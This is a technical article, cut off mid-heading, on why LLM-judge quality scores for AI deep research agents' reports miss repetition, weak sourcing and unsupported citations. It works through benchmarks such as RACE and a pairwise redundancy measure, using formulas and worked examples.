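# Evaluating the long-form reports of deep research agents: why general quality scores miss repetition and weak sourcing

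## What a deep research report is and how it is scored

A deep research agent is an AI system that takes an open-ended question, plans a search, reads many web pages and writes a long report with citations. OpenAI, Google, Perplexity, Anthropic and Alibaba all offer one. *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (Fan, Niu and colleagues, 2025) sorted more than 150,000 queries from users of Alibaba's Qwen agent by subject. Science and technology accounted for 37.3% of the queries and economics and business for 17.2%, with the rest spread over ten other categories, from medicine to sport.

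Researchers usually grade these reports with another language model, which reads the whole text and scores broad qualities such as coverage, clarity and insight. These scores tend to miss repetition across sections, reliance on a few sources, and citations to pages that do not support the claim.

### From a question to a report

Fan and colleagues divide an agent's work into interaction, investigation and synthesis. During interaction, the agent turns a vague request into a research task, often by asking the user questions. Qwen's agent asks several, and better questions were correlated with better reports, though this was observed in only one product and doesn't show causation. During investigation, the agent searches, opens pages, and uses what it finds to decide what to look for next. Agents vary greatly in how much they read. In *RubricAtlas* (2026), which compares ten agents, Claude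 averaged 53 searches and 50 page reads per report, while Gemini averaged 13 searches and 5 page reads.

Agents often do the synthesis, or writing, in pieces. In *FS-Researcher* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), one agent browses the web and saves notes and archived pages in a folder, since the material can far exceed what fits in a model's context. Another agent, with no web access, then writes the report from those notes, one section per session. Zhu and colleagues chose this arrangement because a report written in one go tended to read like a list of facts.

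The agent in Meituan's *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026) splits the work further. Several planners explore the web briefly and propose outlines, which the system merges into one detailed plan. Each section then goes to its own researcher, which searches and writes in parallel with the others without seeing their drafts. A program joins the sections, and an editor model checks the whole draft for overlaps and conflicts. Other editors then revise individual sections on its instructions.

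The editing step matters because independent writers can easily cover the same ground. In one report on portfolio management, a 1992 finding by the economists Fama and French was relevant both to the section on the capital asset pricing model and to a later section on its main rival. The editor kept the detail in the later section and cut the earlier passage to a short mention with a cross-reference. (The cross-reference used a section number that did not appear in that section's heading in the finished report.)

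### How long the reports are

Fan and colleagues collected 100 reports from each of four commercial agents in August and early September 2025.

| Agent | Mean length (tokens) | Standard deviation | Mean claim–source pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6,918 | 4,320 | 109.3 |
| Perplexity | 1,245 | 720 | 24.7 |
| Gemini | 9,235 | 4,345 | 78.3 |
| Qwen | 5,467 | 778 | 116.5 |

A token is a piece of a word and averages about three quarters of a word in English, so the mean report lengths run from roughly 900 to 7,000 words. A claim–source pair is one checkable statement together with one page cited for it, so a statement with two citations counts twice. Gemini's reports were the longest and the most thinly cited. Dividing length by pairs gives one pair per 118 tokens for Gemini, compared with one per 50 for Perplexity and one per 47 for Qwen.

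*DeepResearchEval* (2026) also compares reports from 2025 and gives their lengths in characters. Most agents' reports averaged more than ten thousand characters, and those from Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's agent and the Chinese agent Doubao reached several tens of thousands. Both sets of figures describe the 2025 versions of these products, which the companies have since changed.

A report can have many citations without having many sources. *Unraveling the Ai2 Asta Scholarly Research Assistant Citation System* (2026) examines reports of 1,500 to 4,000 words from Asta, a tool for searching the scientific literature. The median report had 78 in-text citations in one round of collection and 74 in the next, and the same publications recurred throughout.

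### Why there is no answer key

Some tests of web search have answers that a program can check. BrowseComp, for example, asks for facts that are hard to find but easy to verify, so an exact match is enough to grade an answer. By contrast, one query in Fan and colleagues' benchmark asks how the antidepressants sertraline and escitalopram differ and why a doctor would prescribe one over the other, and a good reply could take many forms. In *DeepResearch Bench*, Du, Xu and colleagues (2025) consider it "almost impossible" to establish a definitive standard answer to such questions.

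*CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two reports on Japan's elderly consumer market between 2020 and 2050. One estimates total demand under several scenarios and tests how sensitive the forecast is to its assumptions. The other divides older consumers into groups and looks for business opportunities in each. Both address the task, but a grader using either one as the answer key would mark the other down for omitting things the task didn't require.

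Checking every fact would not solve this, because a report with only three sentences would pass if all three were true. Such a check can catch unsupported statements but cannot penalise a report for what it leaves out, as Huang, Yan and colleagues point out in *DRBench Pro* (2026).

### A small example with three defects

In the following invented example, a user asks whether the city of Norvale should replace its diesel buses with electric ones, and the agent returns a six-sentence report.

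| No. | Section | Text | Cited page |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Costs | An electric bus costs 60% more to buy than a diesel bus but half as much to run. | Bus maker's brochure |
| 2 | Costs | The savings cover the higher price within twelve years. | Bus maker's brochure |
| 3 | Range | A full charge lasts 300 kilometres, enough for every route in Norvale. | Bus maker's brochure |
| 4 | Range | In a neighbouring city's trial, cold weather cut the range by only 5%. | Trial report |
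| 5 | Air quality | Diesel buses cause a third of the soot on the main street. | City air survey |
| 6 | Financing | Although electric buses are dearer at first, their running costs are half those of diesel, so they pay for themselves in twelve years. | Bus maker's brochure |

Sentence 6 restates sentences 1 and 2. This is redundancy, which means repeating information, an argument or an example in another part of the report without adding anything. The repetition also makes it harder to notice that the financing section never explains where the city would find the money.

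Four of the six citations are to one brochure from a company that sells electric buses. The report therefore has high source concentration, which is the degree to which a report's citations come from a few documents or websites. The brochure may be accurate, but nearly the whole case for buying the buses depends on it.

Sentence 4 cites a source that does not support it. Suppose the trial report gives the winter loss as 30%. The range on a cold day is then 210 kilometres instead of 285, and the buses may not manage every route. A reader can only discover this by opening the trial report.

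### The LLM judge

Du and colleagues estimate that an expert needs 30 to 60 minutes to read one deep research report thoroughly. Reading the reports of a dozen agents on a hundred tasks would take at least 600 hours. Most benchmarks therefore use an LLM judge, a language model instructed to grade another model's output, though these judges make errors too. In Du and colleagues' 2025 tests, the judge they chose cost an average of 13 cents per query.

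The judge normally works from a rubric, a written list of criteria. A generic rubric applies the same broad criteria, such as clarity or depth, to every question. Other rubrics list particular facts that a report on one question must contain. A holistic score is a grade the judge gives after reading the whole text, without checking its parts or its sources separately.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) helped establish the use of language models to judge chatbot answers. Its prompts include comparing two answers and grading an answer against a reference. Guides such as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) now list these as standard formats, called pairwise and reference-guided, along with pointwise, in which the model scores a single answer on its own.

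In pointwise scoring, the judge sees one report and gives it an absolute grade. Fan and colleagues had GPT-4o score each report from 0 to 4 on comprehensiveness, coherence, clarity, insightfulness and overall quality, and justify every score in writing. The grades bunched together, with all twenty averages (four agents, five qualities) between 2.93 and 3.80. In preliminary experiments, Du and colleagues also found that models gave uniformly high scores to reports they read in isolation.

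One remedy is to give the judge specific things to look for. *DeepResearchGym* (Ning, Coelho and colleagues, 2025) starts with real search queries and the pages that users clicked on. It extracts the key points from those pages and uses them to assess how well a report meets the user's needs.

Pairwise scoring compares two reports to judge which is better. Wu and colleagues use five levels, from clearly worse to clearly better, and run each comparison twice with the order of the reports swapped, so that position does not decide the result. They combine this with pointwise checks because the better of two reports may still not meet the requirements of the task. A benchmark can also compare every agent with one fixed opponent and count wins, ties and losses. DeepConsult, a set of business questions that Zhu and colleagues used, works this way with OpenAI's agent as the opponent, so OpenAI's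 own entry in their results is all ties.

Reference-guided scoring compares the answer being tested with a chosen reference answer. The reference can be the correct answer when the question is factual, but it has to be another report when the question calls for research.

### How RACE works

DeepResearch Bench has 100 tasks from experts in 22 fields, half in Chinese and half in English. Its quality score, RACE, is reference-based and uses adaptive criteria and dynamic weighting.

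Before the report is scored, a language model removes its citation marks, links, footnotes and reference list, because long or complicated citations can interfere with the scoring. In the Norvale example, this removes the whole right-hand column, so the judge cannot detect that most citations lead to a brochure or that the trial report contradicts sentence 4. DeepResearch Bench checks the cited pages separately, using a method called FACT.

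The judge next reads the task and divides a total weight of 1 among four dimensions:

- comprehensiveness, or whether the report covers the key areas without leaving out important parts
- insight, or how deeply it analyses causes, impacts and trends
- instruction following, or whether it keeps to the topic and answers the question
- readability, which covers structure, language and ease of understanding

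It does this $T$ times, and the final weight of dimension $d$ is the average of the trials:

$$W_d = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T} w_d^{(j)}$$

The prompt includes an example answer for a task on whether to invest in suburban charging stations for electric cars. The weights in that example are 0.35 for insight, 0.30 for comprehensiveness, 0.20 for instruction following and 0.15 for readability.

Within each dimension the judge writes criteria for the particular task, again with weights $w_{d,k}$ that add up to 1. For a task about remote work and commercial property, the example criteria under comprehensiveness include coverage of offices, shops and industrial space (weight 0.20) and differences between cities (0.15). The judge then receives the report and the reference together, compares them on every criterion, and gives each a score $s$ from 0 to 10. Two weighted sums turn these into one number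 per report $R$:

$$S_d(R) = \sum_k w_{d,k}\, s_{R,k}, \qquad S_{\text{int}}(R) = \sum_d W_d\, S_d(R)$$

The final score is the report's share of the combined total:

$$S_{\text{final}} = \frac{S_{\text{int}}(\text{report})}{S_{\text{int}}(\text{report}) + S_{\text{int}}(\text{reference})}$$

Published tables multiply this by 100 and average it over the tasks.

Suppose the judge applies the charging-station weights to the Norvale report and gives it 6 for comprehensiveness, 5 for insight, 7 for instruction following and 8 for readability, while the reference gets 8, 7, 8 and 7. The weighted sums are 6.15 and 7.50, so the final score is 6.15 / (6.15 + 7.50), or 45.1. If the judge then notices that sentence 6 is a repeat and takes two points off readability, the report's sum drops to 5.85 and its final score to 43.8. Cutting the readability mark by a quarter lowers the final score by only 1.2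 points.

Under this formula, a score of 50 means that the two reports earned the same weighted sum, so each has half of the total. A score of 55 means that the judge rated the report about 22% above the reference, since 0.55 / 0.45 is 1.22. Scores near 100 are out of reach in practice, because a perfect report gets only 10 / 18, or 55.6, against a reference that earns 8 out of 10. Small differences on a leaderboard can therefore reflect fairly large differences in the judge's marks.

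The references come from the April 2025 version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research, so that product should score about 50. Du and colleagues measured 48.88 for its reports from that month, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge. *DeepResearch Bench* switched to GPT-5.5 as the judge on 11 May 2026 because Google was about to retire the old one. On the leaderboard of 14 September 2026, which Meituan reproduces, the 2025 Gemini agent scores 49.98.

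Newer agents now score higher than the reference. In Meituan's own tests from September 2026, with GPT-5.5 as the judge, LongCat-DeepResearch scored 55.25, ChatGPT's agent 54.95, Claude's 53.43 and Gemini's 50.21. OpenAI's agent had scored 46.98 in spring 2025 under the earlier judge. The improvement is probably not just due to the change of judge, since the 2025 OpenAI entry scores only 47.84 under the new one.

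All of these numbers are relative to reports that one product generated in April 2025. When Fan and colleagues compared four products a few months later, that product's reports were the longest. A fault that appears in both the reference and the report being scored can also cancel out. If both are repetitive and the judge lowers both weighted sums by a tenth, the final score does not change.

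## What a single quality score can and cannot detect

An LLM judge can find repetition only by comparing passages that may be thousands of words apart, and it can find an unsupported citation only by opening the cited page. Even when the judge finds one of these defects, a holistic score combines it with everything the report does well, so the score may barely change. The case against holistic scores relies on all of these points, but the evidence for them is uneven and is weakest for repetition.

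### Comparing distant passages

Two paragraphs can each be accurate, clear and relevant, and still repeat each other. A report with 60 paragraphs contains 1,770 pairs (60 × 59 / 2), and an instruction to grade clarity from 0 to 4 doesn't require the judge to compare them. But a model that reads the whole report has both passages in its context, and the prompt can ask about repetition. We can't infer from the number of pairs how often judges overlook repetition, though it explains why they might.

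Fan and colleagues claim that judges "often fail to detect" subtle repetition when they assess complete reports, so they built a separate redundancy measure. They don't appear to have tested this claim directly, for example by having a judge score the same report with and without repeated passages.

The results weakly suggest that a clarity score can miss repetition. The definition of clarity includes a lack of redundancy, yet Gemini's reports from August and September 2025 scored highest of the four products on clarity (3.50 out of 4) and lowest on the redundancy measure (3.15, where 4 means no overlap). But Gemini's reports also scored lowest on coherence and overall quality, so repetition may have lowered those scores. With four products and gaps of a few tenths of a point, it's hard to conclude much more.

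Some rubrics cannot detect repetition. The completeness score in *RubricAtlas* comes from yes/no checkpoints, such as whether a report on an oil producer compares it with named rivals. Repeating a passage that has already passed a checkpoint adds nothing to the score, and the formula includes no penalty for it. Padding the reports produced no detectable increase in their scores.

### Pages the judge has not read

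A judge that receives only the report can't check its citations, because it can see that a sentence has a link but not what the linked page contains. RACE's judge isn't even given the links. A judge may recognise a false statement from its training data, but that doesn't show whether the cited source supports the statement, and it is least reliable for recent events.

Wu and colleagues account for this limit in their prompt, which warns the judge that web addresses in a report "are not proof of factual support". For each criterion, the judge may request one narrow outside check, and only if the answer could change the score. It must not lower a score merely because a statement is unverified, or request an audit of every citation. A report can therefore score well even if most of its citations are never checked.

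An audit of individual claims needs far more information than a holistic judge has. In *AgenticFinBench* (2026), a benchmark for financial agents, an auditor first looks for evidence of each claim in the trace, the record of the agent's work, and then checks claims against outside evidence. A claim counts as hallucinated only if the trace does not support it and the outside evidence refutes it. If the auditors had counted every claim without support in the trace as a hallucination, between 42.7% and 91.5% of the flagged claims would have been false alarms, because outside evidence confirmed them.

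### How an average absorbs a defect

If a quality has weight $w$ and a defect lowers that quality's mark by $\delta$, the weighted total falls by only $w\delta$, as happened with the repeated sentence in the Norvale report.

Published results contain much larger differences that averages conceal. Wang, Ming and colleagues (2025), in *LiveResearchBench*, evaluated 17 systems on 100 tasks, with Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 as judges. Two of the 2025 systems have almost the same average:

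| Quality (0–100) | OpenAI o3 Deep Research | Claude 4 Sonnet with web search |
|---|---|---|
| Presentation | 71.3 | 81.9 |
| Consistency | 64.2 | 67.3 |
| Coverage | 85.0 | 49.2 |
| Citation association | 30.9 | 50.8 |
| Average | 62.9 | 62.3 |

Citation association measures whether factual claims have a source attached. OpenAI's agent covered far more of what the tasks required but left many more claims without a citation. The averages don't reflect this difference, which would probably matter a lot to someone choosing between the two agents for a medical or legal question.

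A judge that gives one grade directly, without a formula, can also miss small defects. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), models rated each response ten times with different random seeds. The ratings changed from run to run, clustered near the top of the scale and often tied. A small defect affects the grade only if it lowers it to the next available number, and random variation can easily hide a change of that size. The experiment covered model responses in general, so it doesn't show how large the problem is for long reports.

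*Time to REFLECT* (2026) tests this more directly. Researchers at Yale and IBM took reports by strong agents and selected one passage in each. A language model rewrote that passage to introduce a specific failure and left the rest of the report unchanged. Two annotators with graduate-level expertise then confirmed that the new version contained the failure, that the original didn't, and that the edit had introduced no other major problem. This produced 200 pairs of original and edited reports, with failures of relevance, faithfulness, expression or synthesis.

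Fourteen models scored the reports one at a time. A model succeeded on a pair only if it scored the original strictly higher than the damaged version. The best, GPT-5.3-Codex, succeeded on 47.5% of pairs, compared with 35.0% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 32.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Newer models have since replaced these and may do better.

Ties count as failures, so a judge that scores 47.5% isn't necessarily worse than a coin toss. Gemini 2.0 Flash succeeded on only 4.5% of pairs, probably because it usually gave both versions the same score. The test also can't distinguish a judge that missed the flaw from one that detected it but didn't penalize it, because the score is the same either way.

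### Overall impressions

A judge may also miss a defect because the rest of the report is good. This is a halo effect, in which a rater's general impression influences the marks for separate qualities. The psychologist Edward Thorndike documented it in human ratings in 1920. It is one reason LLM judges considered one criterion at a time, instead of the whole rubric at once, in the main runs of *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026).

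Wang and colleagues saw something similar in an early trial for their benchmark. They asked judges, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, for a single rating on a scale such as 0 to 10, with a description of what each number meant. The ratings agreed with human judgements less than 60% of the time. The judges' explanations mostly gave shallow praise to the whole report, and once a model had formed a positive view, it rarely examined the details. This comes closer than any other evidence to showing that a judge rating a whole report overlooks local defects as it reads. But it relies on the judges' written explanations, which may not reflect how they chose their ratings.

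Language models may not be more prone to the halo effect than people. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measures the effect in essay marking as the correlation that remains between marks for different traits after a statistical model has accounted for differences in essay quality. On one set of essays, the median correlation for the LLM judges was 0.19, compared with 0.36 and 0.47 for two trained human raters. On another, it was 0.37, compared with 0.53 and 0.59. The LLM judges varied a lot, but none exceeded the more halo-prone human on either set. A research report is much longer than these essays and has sources to check, so judges may behave differently when grading one. Still, replacing the LLM judge with a person who gives one overall grade might not help much.

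### Reports with outdated facts

In *DREAM*, Ben Avraham, Li and colleagues (2026) tested RACE on reports with known defects. They chose 20 questions whose answers change quickly, such as the legal status of TikTok in the United States, and had an open-source research agent answer each one three times. One version used information available in December 2025. For the other two, they told the agent to work as if the date were 1 January 2025 or 1 January 2024, and removed later pages from its search results.

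They scored the reports on two of RACE's four dimensions and on their own measure of key facts. For that measure, an agent searches the web for facts that an up-to-date answer needs and turns them into yes/no questions. Their experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5 by default.

| Version of the report | RACE comprehensiveness | RACE insight | Key facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current (December 2025) | 50.02 | 50.54 | 79.35 |
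| Cutoff of January 2025 | 50.04 | 48.78 | 44.80 |
| Cutoff of January 2024 | 44.81 | 41.68 | 22.34 |

RACE responds slightly to outdated information, but not dependably. On average, a report that was almost a year out of date lost less than two points on insight and nothing on comprehensiveness. The comprehensiveness result is partly due to one question, about the US Strategic Bitcoin Reserve, on which the score rose from 48.34 for the current report to 79.21 for the January 2025 version. Without that question, average comprehensiveness falls from 50.10 for the current reports to 48.50 for the January 2025 versions. The January 2025 version scored higher than the current one on 10 of the 20 questions.

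Results on individual questions suggest that RACE detects missing information more readily than outdated information. On a question about the current pope and his policies, comprehensiveness rose from 48.29 to 53.80 and then to 55.75 as the information got older, while the key-facts score fell from 64 to zero. Leo XIV became pope in May 2025, so both older versions described the wrong papacy. On a question about the authority and funding of DOGE, the US government cost-cutting body that began work in January 2025, comprehensiveness fell from 54.17 to 40.46 and then to 23.73. The judge can see that a report written before DOGE existed contains little about it, but a full and fluent account of the previous pope doesn't look incomplete.

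The criteria that RACE generated for the TikTok question help explain this. They cover whether the report identifies the law behind the ban, gives the original deadline for selling the US business and explains how the president could extend it. A careful report from January 2025 could do all of this. The key-facts checklist requires the report to give the current deadline of 23 January 2026 and mention the joint-venture deal of December 2025. On this question, the January 2025 version gained three points on comprehensiveness and seven on insight, while its key-facts score fell from 95.83 to 50.

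These results call for caution because each version came from a separate run of the agent, so the reports differed in more than their dates. The key-facts measure also had an advantage, since it was designed to catch outdated information, yet it still rated the January 2025 version above the current one on two questions. The experiment predates RACE's switch to GPT-5.5 as judge, although Meituan's run with the new judge kept the official prompt and criteria procedure. A judge with more recent training data would know more recent facts but would still fall behind on questions like these unless it could search.

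### Reports with flawed reasoning

A careful reader can often find bad reasoning in the text of a report, whereas an outdated fact may look fine to anyone who reads only the report. For their other test of RACE, Ben Avraham and colleagues wrote ten questions that call for analysis, such as how a 10% price cut would affect an online shop's sales next month. For each question, they generated a sound report and a deliberately flawed one from the same source material. The flawed report was fluent and plausible but included problems such as circular arguments, false equivalences, cherry-picked evidence and unsupported causal claims.

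The flawed reports scored about 9% lower on average than the sound ones under RACE. They scored about 40% lower under the researchers' own measure of reasoning, in which an agent follows a plan for checking the argument and searches for evidence where necessary.

Part of this gap comes from RACE's formula, which compresses differences in the judge's marks. If a sound report scores 50, a 9% fall takes the score to about 45.5, which requires the report's marks to fall by about 17%. The judge's marks therefore changed more than the 9% suggests, though still much less than the specialised measure did.

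Several flawed reports scored higher than their sound counterparts. This inconsistency is more worrying than the average, because someone using RACE to choose between the two versions would sometimes have picked the flawed one. Ten pairs are too few to estimate how often this would happen. Neither experiment added repetition or made a report depend on a few sources, so the results support only by analogy the claim that general quality scores miss those defects.

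### Changing only the writer

The ClaimProbe audit of August 2026 and the ClaimWriter experiment studied this question by improving reports instead of damaging them. Replacing only the component that writes the report cut hallucination by a factor of 2.6 to 4.5, but overall quality scores changed little.

The simplest explanation is that the overall scores mostly measured other things. It's also possible that a stricter writer gave up some breadth or insight, which offset its gains. Either way, a developer who looked only at the overall score would have seen little reason to replace the writer.

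### A separate procedure for each quality

One alternative to a single grade is to measure each quality with a method that suits it. Wang and colleagues do this in DeepEval, the set of measures that accompanies their benchmark.

| Quality | What the judge does |
|---|---|
| Presentation and organisation | Answers ten yes/no questions on matters such as structure, grammar, references and duplicates |
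| Factual and logical consistency | Lists contradictions within the report, each of which lowers the score |
| Coverage | Answers yes/no questions written for the particular task |
| Analysis depth | Compares the report with a baseline agent's report, in both orders |
| Citation association | Lists claims that lack a proper citation, each of which lowers the score |
| Citation accuracy | Opens the cited pages and checks whether they support the claims |

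A judge that has to list contradictions can't just call the report well written. Each contradiction it finds also lowers the consistency score directly, whereas it only might influence an overall grade, along with many other things. For the first five qualities, the measures agreed with human judgements in 82% to 100% of cases. The judges were Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, which had agreed with people less than 60% of the time when they gave a single rating, so the procedure seems to matter as well as the model. The percentages aren't strictly comparable, though, because two people will agree more readily on whether every reference appears in the text than on whether a report deserves 7 or 8 out of 10.

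*Time to REFLECT* also found that judges that examined individual steps or passages detected failures more effectively than judges that scored the agent's work as a whole, particularly structural failures that they had to trace across several stages.

A separate procedure helps most obviously with citation accuracy, because it lets the judge read the cited pages. DeepEval's judge has web access and groups claims that cite the same page, so it needs to open each page only once. It first checks whether the link works and whether the page's topic is relevant, then whether the page supports each claim.

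Wang and colleagues checked the citations of three leading systems on two kinds of task. One of the three, Open Deep Research, had the highest average of all 17 systems (73.7) on the four qualities in the main table, which don't include citation accuracy. But in the market-analysis reports, the judge found more citation errors for Open Deep Research than for the other two, an average of 91.9 compared with 74.2 for Grok-4 Deep Research and 65.0 for GPT-5. In 68.4 of those 91.9 errors, the cited page didn't support the claim.

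Scoring each criterion separately doesn't guarantee that every score will be reliable. A judge that considers one criterion at a time still can't read the cited pages unless someone provides them. Some qualities may also be hard to grade even when the prompt defines them narrowly. *RubricAtlas*, for example, rates a report's completeness separately from the validity of its arguments, but leaves its general validity ratings out of the main score because the two LLM judges agreed too little on them.

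DeepEval doesn't fully solve the problem of averaging. It doesn't measure source concentration, and it checks for duplicates only in the presentation checklist. A report that fails one of the ten questions on that list loses 10 points for presentation, which lowers its average over the four main qualities by 2.5 points.

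## Repetition across sections

Repetition is redundant if readers would lose nothing were the repeated passage deleted. In the Norvale report, sentence 6 is redundant because it adds nothing to sentences 1 and 2.

Some overlap is useful. An executive summary repeats the main findings for people who won't read further, and a conclusion may bring together points that are thousands of words apart. A later section can also elaborate on an earlier claim by adding a figure, a condition or an exception. And a writer can reuse a fact to make a new point. If sentence 6 said that the city could take out a fifteen-year loan because the buses pay for themselves in twelve, it would repeat the twelve-year figure but add a point about financing.

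These cases can be hard to separate in practice. *Nomad* (Jia, Kamboj et al., 2026) describes a system that explores a collection of documents and writes reports on what it finds. The outline of one report, about jobs in health and care, mentions an estimated shortage of 11 million health workers in three sections. One section introduces the problem, the next includes the figure in a table of evidence, and a later one calculates how closing the gap would affect employment. The calculation is a new use of the figure. The table entry is closer to plain repetition, though a reader may well want all the numbers in one place.

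### Five test cases

Fan and colleagues measure redundancy by asking a judge to compare two paragraphs at a time. Their prompt includes five example pairs with the score each should get, from 0 for near-total repetition to 4 for almost none.

| What the two paragraphs contain | Score |
|---|---|
| The same paragraph about teamwork, word for word | 0 |
| The same points about teamwork in different words | 1 |
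| A shared point about exchanging ideas and solving problems, plus benefits of teamwork that only one of them mentions | 2 |
| The Boston Marathon as an example of physical endurance in one and of mental resilience in the other | 3 |
| Teamwork as a source of creativity in one and as a help in resolving conflicts in the other | 4 |

Of the first two pairs, the paraphrase scores one point higher, but arguably both should get the same score. Readers would lose nothing if the second paragraph of either pair were deleted, and under the prompt, the judge should look at information and ignore wording.

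The third pair shows why redundancy between paragraphs is a matter of degree. Only the first paragraph mentions burnout and only the second mentions job satisfaction, so an editor could cut a sentence but not a whole paragraph.

The most troublesome pair is the two paragraphs about marathons. One argues that marathons build stamina because runners train for months, and the other that they build mental toughness because runners have to overcome self-doubt and fatigue. Deleting either would remove an argument. Under the prompt's note that using one example to explain different concepts is not repetition, the pair should score 4, but the model answer gives it 3 because both paragraphs mention the Boston Marathon. The prompt also lists reuse of the same cases, data or sources as a form of repetition, so the judge has conflicting instructions on a situation that comes up constantly in research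 reports.

### The pairwise redundancy score

The full procedure has four steps:

1. Split the report into paragraphs and drop the first and last, because some repetition is acceptable in an introduction or conclusion.
2. Pair up the remaining paragraphs, with a maximum of 30 pairs per report.
3. Give each pair to the judge, which returns a score from 0 to 4, an explanation, a list of the repeated content and its confidence.
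4. Average the scores.

For a report $r$ with $n$ scored pairs, the result is

$$\text{Score}_R(r) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{Score}_R(\text{Pair}_i)$$

A higher score means less redundancy. The judge receives only the two passages it compares, so it doesn't have to search a long text for similar ones. But without the rest of the report, it can't determine whether a paragraph in the middle is a deliberate summary of a long section.

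Dropping paragraphs by position can also remove the repetition. If each section of the Norvale report is one paragraph, the procedure discards the first section, on costs, and the last, on financing, which are the two that repeat each other. That leaves only the sections on range and air quality to compare. They have nothing in common, so the report gets a perfect 4.

The limit of 30 pairs reduces computation, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of paragraphs. In a report with 60 eligible paragraphs, 30 pairs are less than 2% of the total. Fan and colleagues don't specify how they choose the pairs. A random choice would make individual scores noisy but wouldn't bias an average over 100 reports. Taking the first 30 pairs in order would be much worse, because in a report of that length they would all include the same paragraph.

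It's also unclear what counts as a paragraph. Nine eligible paragraphs form 36 pairs, so any report with eleven or more paragraphs should reach the limit. OpenAI's reports were about 5,200 words long but averaged only 25.5 pairs. Unless some pairs are missing for another reason, many of these "paragraphs" must have been 500 words or longer. Perplexity's reports averaged 20.4 pairs in about 930 words, which suggests paragraphs of around 100 words. Two long passages have more opportunities to overlap than two short ones, so the two products' scores may not be fully comparable.

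### The 2025 results

With GPT-4o as the judge, the reports from August and early September 2025 received these average scores out of 4.

| Agent | Redundancy (4 = none) | Clarity | Overall quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 3.71 | 3.46 | 3.07 |
| OpenAI | 3.52 | 3.43 | 3.28 |
| Qwen | 3.50 | 3.33 | 3.54 |
| Gemini | 3.15 | 3.50 | 2.93 |

Perplexity, OpenAI and Qwen rank in the same order on clarity and redundancy, so the mismatch between the two measures comes only from Gemini.

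The wording of the clarity scale makes Gemini's clarity score more surprising. A report should get a 4 only if it has no redundancy, while a 3 allows occasional repetition. If the judge used whole numbers, as the scale suggests, Gemini's average of 3.50 means at least half of its reports got a 4. Clarity also covers fluency, accuracy and consistent style, so the judge may have given top marks for good prose without checking for repetition.

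Overall quality doesn't follow redundancy closely either. Perplexity's reports were the least repetitive but ranked third on overall quality, while Qwen's ranked first with a middling redundancy score. The overall quality score is based on whether the judge likes the report. Fan and colleagues suspect that Gemini's low score partly reflects a bias against very long reports, so it isn't good evidence that the judge detected the repetition.

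It's hard to tell from Gemini's average score of 3.15 how much repetition a reader would notice. The average could mean that 85% of pairs scored 3, for overlap too minor to affect the reading experience, and the rest scored 4. It could also mean that 21% of pairs were complete duplicates and the rest scored 4, but in a report with 30 eligible paragraphs, about 14 would need to have the same content, which seems unlikely. Many small overlaps are a more plausible explanation, and some of them may be examples reused for a new purpose, as in the marathon pair.

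### How the average dilutes repetition

A report with 30 eligible paragraphs has 435 pairs of paragraphs (30 × 29 / 2). If six of the paragraphs have the same content, 15 of those pairs (6 × 5 / 2) consist of two repeated paragraphs. If those 15 pairs score 0 and the other 420 score 4, the average is 4 × 420 / 435, or 3.86. That is higher than the score of any of the four products in the 2025 table, even though five of the report's paragraphs add nothing.

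In general, if $m$ out of $n$ paragraphs say the same thing, the share of pairs affected is

$$\frac{m(m-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

This is roughly the square of $m/n$, so a fifth of the paragraphs account for only 3.4% of the pairs. Adding 30 new paragraphs that repeat nothing would raise the score to 3.97, though the reader would still have to read the same six repetitive paragraphs.

The limit of 30 pairs makes matters worse. If the pairs are a random sample, the probability of missing all 15 repeated ones is

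$$\prod_{i=0}^{14} \frac{405-i}{435-i} \approx 0.34$$

The report would get a perfect 4.00 about a third of the time. The sample would include one repeated pair 39% of the time, for a score of 3.87, and two repeated pairs 20% of the time, for a score of 3.73. All three scores are above the 3.71 average of Perplexity, the best product, so the report would beat that average in more than nine samples out of ten.

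### Counting what a reader could skip

An alternative is to count surplus paragraphs. If a report's $n$ paragraphs fall into $k$ groups, and all the paragraphs in a group make the same point, then one paragraph per group is enough and the surplus share is $(n-k)/n$. The table compares this measure with others for three invented reports of 30 eligible paragraphs each. In report A, six paragraphs make the same point. In report B, five paragraphs each have one duplicate. In report C, every paragraph uses the same example to make a different point, and the judge gives every pair a 3, as in the marathon case.

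| Measure | Report A | Report B | Report C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all pairs | 3.86 | 3.95 | 3.00 |
| Surplus paragraphs | 5 (17%) | 5 (17%) | 0 |
| Largest group of repeats | 6 | 2 | none |
| Pairs scoring 0 or 1 | 15 | 5 | 0 |
| Lowest pair score | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The average puts these reports in the wrong order. Report C contains nothing that a reader could skip, but it scores far below the other two, and below Gemini's 3.15. The average is also different for A and B, although an editor could cut five paragraphs from either.

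The surplus share comes closest to measuring the burden of repetition on the reader, but it needs a rule for grouping paragraphs. Suppose paragraph 4 overlaps with paragraph 11 on costs, and paragraph 11 overlaps with paragraph 20 on range. Linking every overlapping pair would put all three in one group, even if paragraphs 4 and 20 have nothing in common. Requiring every pair within a group to overlap avoids this, but may miss some real repetition.

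Grouping claims instead of paragraphs handles partial overlap better. The six sentences of the Norvale report contain ten claims, if we separate purchase price from running costs in sentence 1 and range from routes in sentence 3. All three claims in sentence 6 appeared earlier, so three of the ten are surplus. The judge still has to make some fine decisions, such as recognising that "dearer at first" adds nothing to "costs 60% more to buy". Mistakes of this kind would add up in a report with a hundred or more claims.

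For someone revising a report, the lowest-scoring pairs are more useful than any total because they show which passages to merge. They are less useful for comparing agents, since a long report with one duplicated paragraph gets the same lowest score as a report that repeats itself throughout. The full distribution of scores separates those two cases, and it would also show whether Gemini's 3.15 came from a few duplicates or many 3s. However, an unrepresentative sample of pairs would distort the distribution, and finding the worst pair requires checking every pair.

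### Nomad's distinctness score

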